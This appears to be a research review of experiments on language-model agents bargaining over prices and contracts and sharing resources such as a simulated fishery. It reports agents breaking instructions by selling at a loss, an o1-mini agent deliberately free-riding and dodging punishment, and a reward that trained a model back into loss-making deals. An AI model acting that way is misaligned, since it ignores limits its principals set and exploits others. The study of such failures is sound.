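Capability had much less influence than announced patience on how the agents divided the surplus. Liang and Xu found that the two sides' announced patience explained 90 percent of the variation their design produced in the buyer's share. Capability, the level of demand and the order of moves together explained the other 10 percent.

Much of this result follows from the chosen discount factors. In Rubinstein's formula, a buyer who goes first gets 94 percent of the surplus with a factor of 0.9 against the seller's 0.4. Swapping the two factors cuts the buyer's share to 16 percent. When patience differs this much, other variables can have little effect. The 90 percent figure also doesn't account for which company made the model, so it can't be used to compare the effect of patience with that of the developer.

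A company that sends an agent to negotiate can write any discount factor into its prompt, regardless of how much delay would hurt the company. Liang and Xu therefore see patience as a setting, and they found that the best value depends on the model and on whether it is buying or selling. However, their experiment told both sides the two discount factors as facts. In a real negotiation, a seller has no particular reason to believe a buyer's agent that claims to be in no hurry.

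### How the developer can outweigh capability

In self-play, buyers received 40 percent with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen. These shares should not be judged against an even split, because the seller was the more patient side in two of the four patience settings and the buyer in only one. Averaged over all the settings and both orders of play, Rubinstein's formula gives the buyer about 43 percent, without accounting for the buyer's private knowledge of demand. OpenAI's models were therefore close to the formula, while Qwen's sellers gave away far more than it predicts.

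Each of these averages covers only three models. The OpenAI models ranged from 38 to 42 percent, the Google models from 44 to 54 percent, and Alibaba's Qwen models from 53 to 91 percent. The spread among the Qwen models is larger than the gap between the Qwen and OpenAI averages.

Liang and Xu had the three flagship models negotiate with one another to find out whether Qwen's buyers are strong or its sellers weak. As sellers, Qwen3-Max kept only 27 percent of the surplus and Gemini 3 Pro kept 48 percent. Gemini 3 Pro took 67 percent as a buyer. Changing which company's model sold and which bought shifted the split by 7 to 18 percentage points.

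Qwen3-Max found good terms but let the buyer have most of the benefit. In self-play it created 98.7 percent of the possible surplus, slightly more than GPT-5.2, and the flagship models signed no losing contracts. A company that chose its sales agent by general ability could easily pick Qwen3-Max despite this weakness.

*Project Deal* could not have found a difference between developers, because Opus and Haiku come from the same one. Its result agrees with Liang and Xu's finding that, among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.2 got better terms than GPT-5-mini. Upgrading to a more capable model from the same company is therefore likely to get better terms. Switching to an equally capable model from another company may help more or make things worse.

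It is unclear why the companies' models differ, but part of the difference comes from how they talk. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, GPT-5-mini's buyer share rose from 41.9 to 51.3 percent, while the two newer Gemini models shifted in favour of the seller. The three companies still ranked in the same order. The study included no Claude models. Every agent also received the same kind of prompt, so a prompt written for a particular model might change the ranking.

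### Winners in a simpler price game

In *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), Ríos, Manrique and colleagues had six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude, bargain over an item. The item cost the seller 40 and was worth 60 to the buyer, and neither side knew the other's limit. Each model played 20 games as seller and 20 as buyer against each of the six models, including itself, for a total of 120 games in each role.

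Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that tended to earn more than its opponents as both buyer and seller. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the second-best seller but clearly underperformed as a buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles, although it scores almost as well as GPT-4.1 on general benchmarks. As with Qwen3-Max, general ability was a poor predictor of bargaining results.

These rankings come from a single pair of limits, and a second test suggests that other limits could change them. Ríos and colleagues had each model play against itself as they widened the gap between the two limits from 10 to 90. Sellers earned more when the gap was small, and buyers earned more when it was large. The advantage shifted from sellers to buyers at a gap of about 50 for Claude and about 65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

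Ríos and colleagues call these tipping points strategic signatures and suggest that Gemini places a higher value on what it sells. A simpler explanation is that the sellers, who did not know what the item was worth to the buyer, based their prices on their own costs. At the tipping point both sides earn the same, so the price is halfway between the seller's cost and the buyer's limit. That is 25 above cost for Claude and about 32 for Gemini. If a seller adds a roughly fixed margin to its cost, any further increase in the buyer's limit benefits the buyer.

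The sellers' opening prices did follow habits of this kind. In another 100 games of self-play, sellers' costs varied between 20 and 40 and buyers' limits between 60 and 80, but the opening offers clustered around a few round numbers, often 50, which is at least 10 below what any of these buyers would have paid. The first offer also largely determined the final price, with a correlation of 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini had the best results against other models even though its own final prices stayed closer to the opening offer than Claude's, so resistance to anchoring is unlikely to explain its success.

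### Exploiting a weaker agent or making fewer mistakes

Ríos and colleagues conclude that some models systematically exploit weaker ones. Higher earnings alone don't establish exploitation, because in a price negotiation whatever one side fails to claim goes to the other. A model can therefore earn more than its opponent just by making fewer mistakes.

A model exploits its opponent if it changes its play to take advantage of the opponent's weakness, or if its strategy succeeds only because the opponent is weak. For example, o1's success in groups with GPT-4o depended on GPT-4o's contributions. A mistake, by contrast, leaves a model worse off against any opponent.

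The losing contracts in Liang and Xu's study were mistakes. The baseline models faced copies of themselves, so no stronger model could have led them into a bad deal. The models broke an explicit instruction and often wasted part of the surplus. The Haiku agent's $40 listing for the ruby was probably a mistake too, since it set the low price before anyone had bargained with it. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, the newer Claude Haiku 5.5 also overpaid a simple pricing program that could not adapt to its opponent.

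One test for exploitation is whether a stronger model gains more against a weak opponent than against a strong one. Liang and Xu's games between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini allow a rough version of this test. The table gives the buyer's share of the surplus. The 52 percent figure is inferred from their finding that swapping the two models' roles changed the buyer's share by roughly 17 points.

| Buyer | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
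| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | about 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 35.2% | 41.9% |

Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.2 as the buyer adds less than 3 points against a GPT-5.2 seller but about 10 against a GPT-5-mini seller. The larger gain against the weaker seller suggests that GPT-5.2 takes advantage of GPT-5-mini's mistakes, since a buyer that only avoided its own mistakes might be expected to gain a similar amount against both. GPT-5.2 may not have recognised that its opponent was weak, though, because a buyer that always pushes a little further would also gain more from a seller that concedes easily.

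Even so, GPT-5.2 gets only about half of the surplus when it buys from GPT-5-mini. It takes nearly 65 percent when it sells to GPT-5-mini, but it also takes 62 percent when it sells to a copy of itself. Most of its advantage over the weaker buyer therefore comes from the seller's position, which includes greater patience in two of the four settings. Only about 3 percentage points come from the gap in capability.

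*Project Deal* does not establish whether Opus takes a larger share from Haiku. Anthropic estimated one average effect for having Opus as the seller and another for having it as the buyer, but did not report whether Opus sellers gained more from Haiku buyers than from Opus buyers on the same item. The prices also can't be converted into shares of the surplus without knowing the lowest price the seller would accept and the highest the buyer would pay.

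A program can protect users of weaker agents from some bad deals by checking whether a contract would lose money before the agent signs it. Liang and Xu recommend such a check for models below the mid-tier. It would catch the baseline models' losing contracts, but it would approve every sale in which Qwen3-Max kept only a quarter of the surplus, because those sales were still profitable. The agent's owner may not notice the poor deal either, as the Haiku users did not. According to Realtid, Anthropic's researchers suggest that AI agents may need a test of whether they have understood the person they represent, and a certification like that of American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price for their clients.

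## Does hard bargaining pay against other agents?

In *Project Deal*, people who asked for an aggressive agent gained no measurable benefit. Two much larger experiments had results that seem to conflict. The model with the boldest demands earned the most in a tournament of 15,000 price negotiations, but friendly agents did better than ruthless ones in a competition with more than 180,000.

A tough demand wins more if the other side agrees and nothing if it leaves. When a failed negotiation yields nothing, an agent's average share of the surplus is its average share in completed deals multiplied by its deal rate, the fraction of negotiations that end in a deal. A seller that gets 50 percent of the surplus every time does as well as one that gets 80 percent but reaches a deal in only five of eight negotiations.

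### Fifteen thousand price negotiations

Bergemann and colleagues ran the tournament with five models. Each model bought from and sold to all five, including itself. Every pairing negotiated over the same 600 products from Craigslist and Amazon. The buyer's limit was above the seller's for 400 of them, and no price suited both for the other 200. Neither side knew the other's limit or whether a deal was possible. The seller named a price first, and talks could last up to ten rounds.

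The same instructions advised all the agents to open aggressively, make smaller and smaller concessions, and leave if necessary, so the tournament compares how different models carry out a tough strategy. The table covers the 400 products for which a deal was possible.

| Model | Surplus share as buyer | Deal rate as buyer | Surplus share as seller | Deal rate as seller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
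| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 77.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 72.6% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 94.4% | 49.6% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 57.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 57.6% | 94.9% |

o3 had the largest share and the highest deal rate in both roles. As a seller, it closed less than 1 percentage point more deals than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is too small a difference to mean much. But it took 77 percent of the surplus where they took 58, apparently without losing deals. It could have closed as few as 71 percent of its sales and still matched GPT-4.1's average take.

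Sellers generally did better than buyers, which Bergemann and colleagues attribute to the seller's opening price. The market prices that agents could look up may also have helped sellers, because a seller's limit was always at least 10 percent below the product's lowest past price. For example, one hair dryer had sold for between $365 and $430, so its seller's limit was at most $329. Even at the lowest past price, the seller would have made a profit of at least $36.

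### A high opening and fast concessions

As a seller, o3 opened at 3.04 times its limit on average, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. o3 also conceded the fastest. At each step it gave up 55 percent of the gap between its current price and its limit, compared with 52 percent for GPT-4.1 and 43 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The next table applies these averages to a seller with a limit of 100. Real negotiations were less regular, but the table shows how the two habits combine.

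| Seller | Opening price | Second price | Third price | Fourth price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 304 | 192 | 141 | 119 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 206 | 160 | 134 | 120 |
| GPT-4.1 | 207 | 151 | 125 | 112 |

o3's first concession is 112, more than its whole limit, yet it still asks 41 more than GPT-4.1 afterwards. The concession costs o3 little, because few buyers would have paid 304 anyway. It also gives the buyer a reason to stay. A buyer who doesn't know whether a deal is possible might reasonably leave a seller who sticks to 304, since that could be close to the seller's limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached similar prices by starting lower and conceding more slowly, but it lost more sales than any other seller.

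Buyers differed less in their openings, with first counter-offers 34 to 40 percent below the seller's price. Gemini 2.5 Flash opened 37 percent below, a larger cut than GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-V3 made, although Bergemann and colleagues describe it as a cautious buyer with low aggressiveness. It stood out for how quickly it conceded afterwards, giving up 67 percent of the distance between its bid and its limit at each step, compared with 47 percent for o3.

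A buyer that concedes quickly also loses more deals, possibly because it runs out of room to raise its offer. After two concessions, Flash would have used up 89 percent of its room, and o3 only 72 percent. If the seller's price is still high at that point, Flash has almost nothing left to offer and may give up. Its results against different sellers fit this explanation. Flash closed 83.0 percent of its purchases from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the slowest seller to concede, and 91.5 percent of those from o3, the fastest. The other three sellers fall between them in order of concession speed. However, Flash got only 11.6 percent of the surplus when it bought from o3.

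The five models differ in many ways, so the tournament alone can't show that o3's high opening caused its success. Oh and colleagues varied the opening price directly, having sellers ask either $520 or $550 for a camera. The higher opening generally led to a higher final price.

### Did o3 adapt to its buyers?

Bergemann and colleagues interpret o3's success as price discrimination, charging each buyer according to what it is willing to pay. In their view, opening high and then conceding lets the seller discover how much each buyer will resist. They point out that o3 took 88.4 percent of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 67.7 percent from a copy of itself. GPT-4.1's results show a similar pattern, though. The table gives the seller's share.

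| Buyer | GPT-4.1 sells | o3 sells |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 44.5% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.1% | 80.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.2% | 88.4% |

GPT-4.1's share varied by 29 percentage points across buyers, and o3's by 21. Weak buyers gave up more to both sellers. o3's advantage over GPT-4.1 was smallest against Flash, the weakest buyer, and largest against o3 itself, though o3 also had less room to improve on GPT-4.1's share against Flash. A simpler reading is that o3's bargaining raised the price for every buyer.

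### Sellers who should have left

The 200 products for which no permitted deal was possible test whether an agent can walk away. When o3 was the buyer, three sellers sometimes sold at a loss, which their instructions prohibited. GPT-4.1 did so in 11.5 percent of these negotiations, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 3.5 percent. The averages imply that these three never did so with any other buyer.

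o3 almost always stayed within its own limit, so it gained from these purchases while the seller lost more than o3 gained. A limit written into the prompt protects an agent only if the agent still follows it after several rounds of pressure. o3 never sold to its own copy at a loss.

### Warm and dominant prompts

The larger experiment varied the prompt and ran every agent on the same model, GPT-4o-mini. A team led by Michelle Vaccaro and Jared Curhan at MIT invited people from more than 40 countries to write the agents' negotiating instructions. In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. In the main round, each of 197 agents bargained with every other agent over a used chair, a rental contract and an employment contract.

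GPT-4.5 then rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and, separately, for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and showing understanding of the other side. Dominance meant being firm and pressing one's own interests, for example by opening high or using an outside option. A prompt could score high on both.

The table shows how much more or less an agent earned on average when its prompt scored 50 points higher on one scale and the same on the other. A failed negotiation counted as zero dollars in the two sales and 500 points in the two contracts. A dash means the data show no clear effect.

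| Game and average earnings | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, completed deals only | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, completed deals only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used table ($37) | +$6 | −$6 | – | – |
| Used chair ($28) | +$3 | – | +$3 | +$4 |
| Employment contract (1,634 points) | +112 | −33 | – | +28 |
| Rental contract (1,900 points) | +226 | −90 | – | – |

In three of the four games, warmer agents earned less per deal but more overall, because they completed more deals. Dominance raised earnings per deal in two games and had no clear effect on the deal rate in any of them.

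In the two contracts, warmer agents also created more combined value for both sides across all negotiations, because fewer of their negotiations failed. The deals they completed had no more combined value than other agents' deals.

In all four games, an agent gained more from its opponent's warmth than from its own. In the table sale, 50 extra points of warmth were worth about $6 to the agent that had them and $13 to its opponent.

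Warmth and dominance together account for about 1 percent or less of the variation in earnings, so they explain little about any single negotiation. Participants wrote their own prompts, so the warm prompts may also have differed in other ways, such as how carefully the participant had planned the negotiation.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal" that was told to use ruthless tactics and disregard fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", was told to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much as possible from the deal. It did well at reaching deals, creating value and claiming value. The overall winner, "NegoMate", reasoned through its goals and limits before each negotiation.

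The overall ranking also counted the impression an agent made on its opponents, which favours friendly agents, but the earnings in the table don't depend on that score. Many participants still seem to have drawn the opposite lesson from the preliminary round. Those who entered both rounds made their prompts less warm and more dominant, on average, for the second.

### Friendly words and firm prices

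The two experiments mostly measure different things. Bergemann and colleagues measured the size and timing of offers and told every agent to be professional, so they did not test whether rudeness helps. The competition's warmth score measured the agent's manner, and an agent can be friendly without lowering its price.

In one chair sale, the seller's prompt scored 95 for warmth and 20 for dominance. The seller asked $100, and the buyer mentioned that a local shop sold a similar chair for $120. The seller thanked the buyer and dropped to $90, then to $85, even though the shop's higher price should have strengthened the seller's position. The buyer was just as polite but named $80 and stuck to it.

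o3's fast concessions and a warm agent's friendliness may also help for the same reason, by giving the other side a reason to keep talking. The ruthless agent gave its opponents less reason to stay. But o3 could afford its concessions because it had opened so high, while the warm seller started at $100 and had less to give away.

Warmth was probably worth more in the competition because more negotiations failed there. Average deal rates in its four games ranged from 63 to 75 percent, compared with 86 to 98 percent for the models in the tournament. In the supply-contract experiment by Liang and Xu, agents reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time. When nearly every negotiation succeeds, warmth can add few deals, while an agent that gives more away still gets less from each deal. Neither experiment varied warmth in newer models, so this remains a prediction.

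Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, reports Curhan's caveat that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may stay even if the other treats it coldly. The sellers who made losing sales to o3 also stayed, even though leaving would have been better for them. This suggests that a strong agent may be able to extract a great deal, whatever its manner, when the other side doesn't walk away from a bad deal.

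### Training an agent to hold out or to close

Bergemann and colleagues also tried to train two small Qwen3 models to bargain better. Each model first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had played against itself, then trained against GPT-4.1 with reinforcement learning. The table gives results against GPT-4.1, with surplus share first and deal rate second.

| Model and role | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
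| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B as buyer | 23%, 97% | 45%, 72% | 22%, 96% |
| Qwen3-14B as seller | 39%, 97% | 58%, 49% | 40%, 99% |
| Qwen3-8B as buyer | 22%, 70% | 41%, 86% | 20%, 70% |
| Qwen3-8B as seller | 33%, 80% | 61%, 70% | 32%, 78% |

Imitation raised the surplus share in every row and lowered the deal rate in all but one. The exception was Qwen3-8B as a buyer, which had done so poorly before that imitation improved both figures. Reinforcement learning then returned both figures almost to their starting values.

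Holding out raised the average take in three of four cases. As a buyer, Qwen3-14B rose from 23 to 32 percent of the available surplus after imitation, despite losing deals. As a seller, it fell from 38 to 29 percent because it now failed to close half its sales. The 8-billion-parameter model gained in both roles.

Bergemann and colleagues trace the reversal to the reward. The model earned its share of the surplus if it completed a deal, and zero on that part of the reward if the negotiation failed. Accepting 20 percent was therefore always better than walking away, and the model learned to close deals. This explains the recovery in deals but doesn't fully explain the loss of surplus. This part of the reward measures the average take, which was lower after reinforcement learning than after imitation in three of the four rows, so a model that had learned to maximise it would have kept holding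 out.

Other parts of the reward may have contributed. A model could earn up to 1.5 of the 2.5 available points by issuing valid commands and making consistent offers, without bargaining well. Long talks were also risky, because a negotiation that grew too long for the model's memory earned nothing. The opponent may matter too. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, a similar reward made Qwen3-8B tougher, but its opponent was an untrained copy of itself instead of GPT-4.1.

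The reward had a clearer flaw in negotiations where no deal was possible. Selling at a loss earned the same zero as correctly walking away, so the reward did not favor walking away. Imitation learning had cut the share of these negotiations in which Qwen3-8B sold to GPT-4.1 at a loss from 4.0 percent to 0.5 percent, but reinforcement learning brought it back to 4.0 percent. Against o3-mini, which Qwen3-8B had not faced in training, the rate rose to 6.5 percent. Bergemann and colleagues propose explicitly penalizing deals that break the agent's own limit.

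## Can groups of equal agents preserve a shared resource?

A seller can refuse a bad offer, but someone who fishes a shared lake has no veto over how much the other boats take. A commons can therefore collapse even when all its users have the same rights and the same information.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduced GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), the usual test of whether groups of equal language-model agents can preserve a shared resource. All GovSim agents have the same roles and rights, whereas in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) one agent may take everything the others leave.

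### One month at the lake

Five agents, all running the same model, fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month has four steps:

1. Each agent privately decides how many tons to catch.
2. The program carries out all the catches at once and announces who took what.
3. The agents discuss the situation in free text.
4. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and the game is over. Otherwise it ends after twelve months.

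When the lake is full, the agents can take 50 tons a month (10 each) indefinitely. If each takes 12, the remaining 40 tons grow back to 80, and each can then take at most 8 without shrinking the stock. If each takes 12 again in the second month, the remaining 20 tons grow to 40, which isn't enough for everyone to take 12 a third time. If each agent takes 20 in the first month, they empty the lake before they have talked to each other.

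Piatti and colleagues wrote two more versions with the same arithmetic. In the pasture version, shepherds decide how many sheep to graze on 100 hectares of shared grass. In the pollution version, factory owners decide how much to produce, and each pallet of goods pollutes 1 percent of a river. The instructions encourage neither greed nor restraint.

### Which groups survived

Each model played 15 games, five of each version. Groups of GPT-4o lasted all twelve months in 8 games, Claude 3 Opus in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. Groups of the other models never did. The models tested were the leading ones of early 2024, so the figures are now mainly a baseline.

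In the worst groups, agents running Claude 3 Haiku or Llama-3-70B ended with an average of exactly 20 units each, a fifth of a full lake, so they had taken everything in the first month. Sustainable fishing would have given each agent 120 units over the year. Even a completely selfish agent would prefer that, unless it expected the others to empty the lake anyway.

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated only the fishery scenario, with three runs per model. The same models passed and failed as in the original study. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo survived every run, which is better than their original averages, but those averages also include the pasture and pollution scenarios, where models had done worse. The reproduction therefore confirms the ranking only for the fishery, the easiest of the three scenarios.

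A group can also survive while managing its resource poorly. Agents running GPT-4o caught only 71 of a possible 120 tons each, while those running the newer DeepSeek-V3 caught 119.

Curvo and colleagues also put different models in the same group. Groups made up only of GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month, but a single copy grouped with four copies of DeepSeek-V3 survived every run. In one conversation, after a GPT-4o-mini agent had taken 20 tons, a DeepSeek-V3 agent proposed a limit of 10 each, and the GPT-4o-mini agent accepted. With two copies of GPT-4o-mini in the group, only one run in three survived, and with three or four the lake collapsed almost at once. The agents fish before their first discussion, so persuasion can work only if enough fish remain after the first catch.

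### What talking adds

Piatti and colleagues tested the value of discussion by removing it for the four models that had survived more than a tenth of their games. Without discussion, the agents overused the resource by 22 percent more. When discussion was allowed, the agents agreed in most conversations on limits at or below the sustainable level.

These agreements relied very little on threats. GPT-4-turbo classified 54 percent of the agents' statements as negotiation, 45 percent as information, and 1 percent under a category that covers both punishing others and making excuses for oneself. A newcomer could upset an agreement. After four GPT-4o agents had played for three months, Piatti and colleagues added a fifth, instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The survival rate fell from 53 to 33 percent, but in some runs the newcomer took a large first catch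 and then cut back after the others objected.

### What if everybody did that?

Piatti and colleagues suspected that the failing models couldn't predict the effects of their catches. They borrowed an idea from moral philosophy called universalization, judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone takes more than a certain amount, the resource will shrink next month. Groups given this sentence survived four months longer on average.

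In the reproduction, GPT-4o-mini agents emptied the lake in the first month without this sentence, but with it they each harvested a perfect 120 tons. With Llama-3-8B, the sentence extended the lake's survival from two months to twelve. It didn't improve the results of two older Llama-2 models.

The sentence includes the sustainable limit, already calculated, so it works at least as much by supplying that number as by stating a moral principle. But an agent that cared only about this month's catch would have no reason to change its behaviour after reading it, so most of these models were apparently willing to hold back once they knew by how much. The representative in Ali's voting game improved in a similar way when it could see how many groups would gain from each plan.

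Two other results suggest that weak models were not calculating much. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch with no group involved, none chose a sustainable one more than 30 percent of the time. Scores on this test explained 92 percent of the variation in survival time between models, but more capable models tend to do better on both, so the correlation can't show that this skill was decisive.

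The other result comes from a version by Curvo and colleagues in which housemates must remove trash before it makes the house unlivable. The mathematics is the same as in the fishery, yet nearly every model succeeded, including most of those that had emptied the lake. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the cause is loss aversion, a tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. But part of the explanation is probably simpler, since an agent that just names a large number will take too many fish in one game and remove plenty of trash in the other.

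### Fishing first because others will

An agent that knows how fish regrow may still overfish if it expects everyone else to. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim without discussion on Qwen3.5-35B, a much newer model. They changed only the reasoning steps in the prompt and ran 50 games of each version.

Groups given a basic prompt to reason and act lasted an average of 3.2 of the 12 months. Groups prompted to predict the other agents' actions and respond to them lasted only 3.9 months, because agents who predicted that others would harvest took this as a reason to harvest first. Groups lasted 10.2 months when a third prompt had each agent work out from the situation how the group should divide the resource and then take its own share, though the prompt never stated a safe amount.

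When Yuan and colleagues removed the step in the third prompt where agents check whether the resource is contested, the agents agreed on equal shares of the full stock instead of only the part that would grow back, and survival fell to about 7 months.

### Poor foresight or self-interest?

Researchers can separate these explanations by calculating what selfish but far-sighted players would do, as Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) did in *Draining the Energy Commons*. Four copies of a model manage the electricity supply of four users who share an energy reserve. The reserve refills fastest when it is half full and not at all when it is empty. Each agent is told to keep its own supply going for as long as the run lasts. It is also warned that heavy use can reduce what is available later, but it isn't asked to preserve the reserve. The agents can't communicate and aren't told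 that the run lasts 24 rounds.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept demand constant and varied how fast the reserve refills. The table shows how far the reserve was below its most productive level, averaged over the run. The last two rows are calculated outcomes for selfish players who are patient (a discount factor of 0.95 per round) or impatient (0.90). The patient players value electricity ten rounds from now at 60 percent of electricity today, and the impatient ones at 35 percent.

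| Players | Demand equals the fastest refill | Demand 10% higher | Demand 20% higher | Demand 20% higher, more reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 13.2% | 39.4% | 46.3% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.5% | 24.1% | 45.5% | 10.2% |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.0% | 35.5% | 57.6% | 58.1% |
| Patient selfish players | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| Impatient selfish players | 0.0% | 35.6% | 58.2% | – |

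All three models preserved the reserve when it could meet everyone's demand. When it couldn't, they drained it. In the scarcest condition, the reserve was effectively empty at some point in 29 of 30 runs with low reasoning effort. Patient selfish players would have cut their use early and sustained the reserve, so self-interest alone doesn't explain the collapse. The models behaved much like selfish players who care too little about later rounds.

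The models may have been impatient, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out that limited planning, a poor grasp of how the reserve refills or a failure to coordinate would produce the same pattern. The calculated players also face a game that never ends, while a model might suspect that its run will stop soon. More reasoning helped Gemini a great deal but not GPT or Grok, so it seems unlikely that all three had simply failed to do the calculations.

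### Punishment among equals

Self-interest is easier to see in a public goods game, because nothing regrows and a player can't secure its own future supply by holding back. Li and Shirado's reasoning models mostly kept their points in these games, but the models couldn't punish anyone. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) added a way to punish, following an experiment that Özgür Gürerk and colleagues had run with people in 2006.

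Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joins one of two groups, then decides how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among the group's members. If all seven are in one group and an agent contributes 20 tokens, its contribution grows to 32 and each member receives about 4.6 of them, so the contributor loses about 15.4 while the others gain.

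One group allows sanctions, and its members have another 20 tokens to spend on one another. Each token spent either gives the target 1 token or takes 3 away. If everyone contributes everything and nobody uses sanctions, each agent earns 52 tokens per round, compared with 40 if nobody contributes. The agents can't talk, and their labels change every round, so nobody can build a reputation.

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Contributed 5 or less | Chose the group with sanctions |
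| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People (2006) | 18.3 | – | 92.9% in the final rounds |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% |
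| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% |

Every reasoning model contributed less on average than every standard model. o1-mini understood the rules and free-rode. It mostly avoided the group where others could punish it, and in one round it wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

However, o3-mini's average contribution rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens. The high-effort figure comes from a single run that swung between cooperation and defection, so it may not hold up, but "reasoning corrupts" is still too simple a summary. Also, all the reasoning models in the study came from OpenAI.

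That high-effort group earned 37 tokens per agent per round, less than if nobody had contributed or punished. Punishment probably explains this, since every token spent on it destroys four in total. Punishment is therefore worthwhile only if it changes what the target does next.

People in the original experiment punished about five times for every three rewards. All the models rewarded more often than they punished, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt whether the models understand deterrence. But no agent using the four standard models contributed 5 tokens or less, so these agents rarely had much to punish, and we don't know how they would respond to a determined free-rider.

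### Friends, rivals and neutral colleagues

Developers can also try to change how agents see each other. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) added a description to the fishery prompts of how favourably the agents regard one another, how much they trust one another's statements, or how readily they follow one another's proposals. The researchers tested four models and scored each group mainly on survival and overuse.

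Groups of three scored higher with positive relationships than with negative ones in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the difference exceeded the statistical uncertainty in 10. The benefit was much less reliable when compared with groups told nothing about relationships. In groups of five, Llama-3.3-70B improved substantially in several set-ups, GPT-4.1 barely changed, and GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen-3-32B sometimes did worse.

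Telling agents that all their relationships were neutral lowered the score in 11 of 12 comparisons with prompts that didn't describe relationships. A model may treat a statement of neutrality as a sign that it has no obligations to the other agents. Developers who want a neutral baseline are probably better off leaving relationships out of the prompt.

### Letting the agents make the rules

Groups of people often protect a shared resource by choosing leaders or making rules. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) had candidates propose fishing policies and the other agents vote on them. Elected leadership raised the groups' welfare scores by 55.4 percent and their survival time by 128.6 percent, even though the winner's policy only guided the agents, who still chose their own catches.

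Rehm (2026) made the rules binding in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*. In this version, GovSim-SelfGovern, agents write laws as short Python programs. The software tests each law on a copy of the game and shows voters its immediate effects. A law that wins a majority runs automatically every round. Laws can limit catches, fine agents, transfer savings or remove an agent from the game. Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round and starves if its catch and savings fall short.

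The easiest version uses the usual lake of 100, which yields 50 a round, while the group needs only 35. This version best shows what recent models achieve under equal rules. The table gives the number of runs, out of five, that lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving.

| Model | Without laws | With laws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 5 |
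| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 3 | 5 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0 | 0 |

Laws raised the overall success rate from 52.5 to 75 percent, but the difference is no longer statistically significant after Rehm's correction for six comparisons. The GPT and Claude models tested here were not their developers' strongest at the end of 2026, so larger models may well do better.

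Without laws, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 failed for opposite reasons. Claude Haiku 4.5 overfished in every round, and its lake collapsed after two or three. Mistral Large 3 never overfished, and its lake lasted all twelve rounds in every run, but most of its agents starved, which neither greed nor impatience explains. GPT-5.4 Mini had a perfect record because its agents averaged exactly 7 units each per round, the minimum they needed to survive, which happens to be safe in a lake this size. When Rehm shrank the lake, the same model failed every time unless Rehm also turned on extended reasoning.

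### Laws that would remove a member

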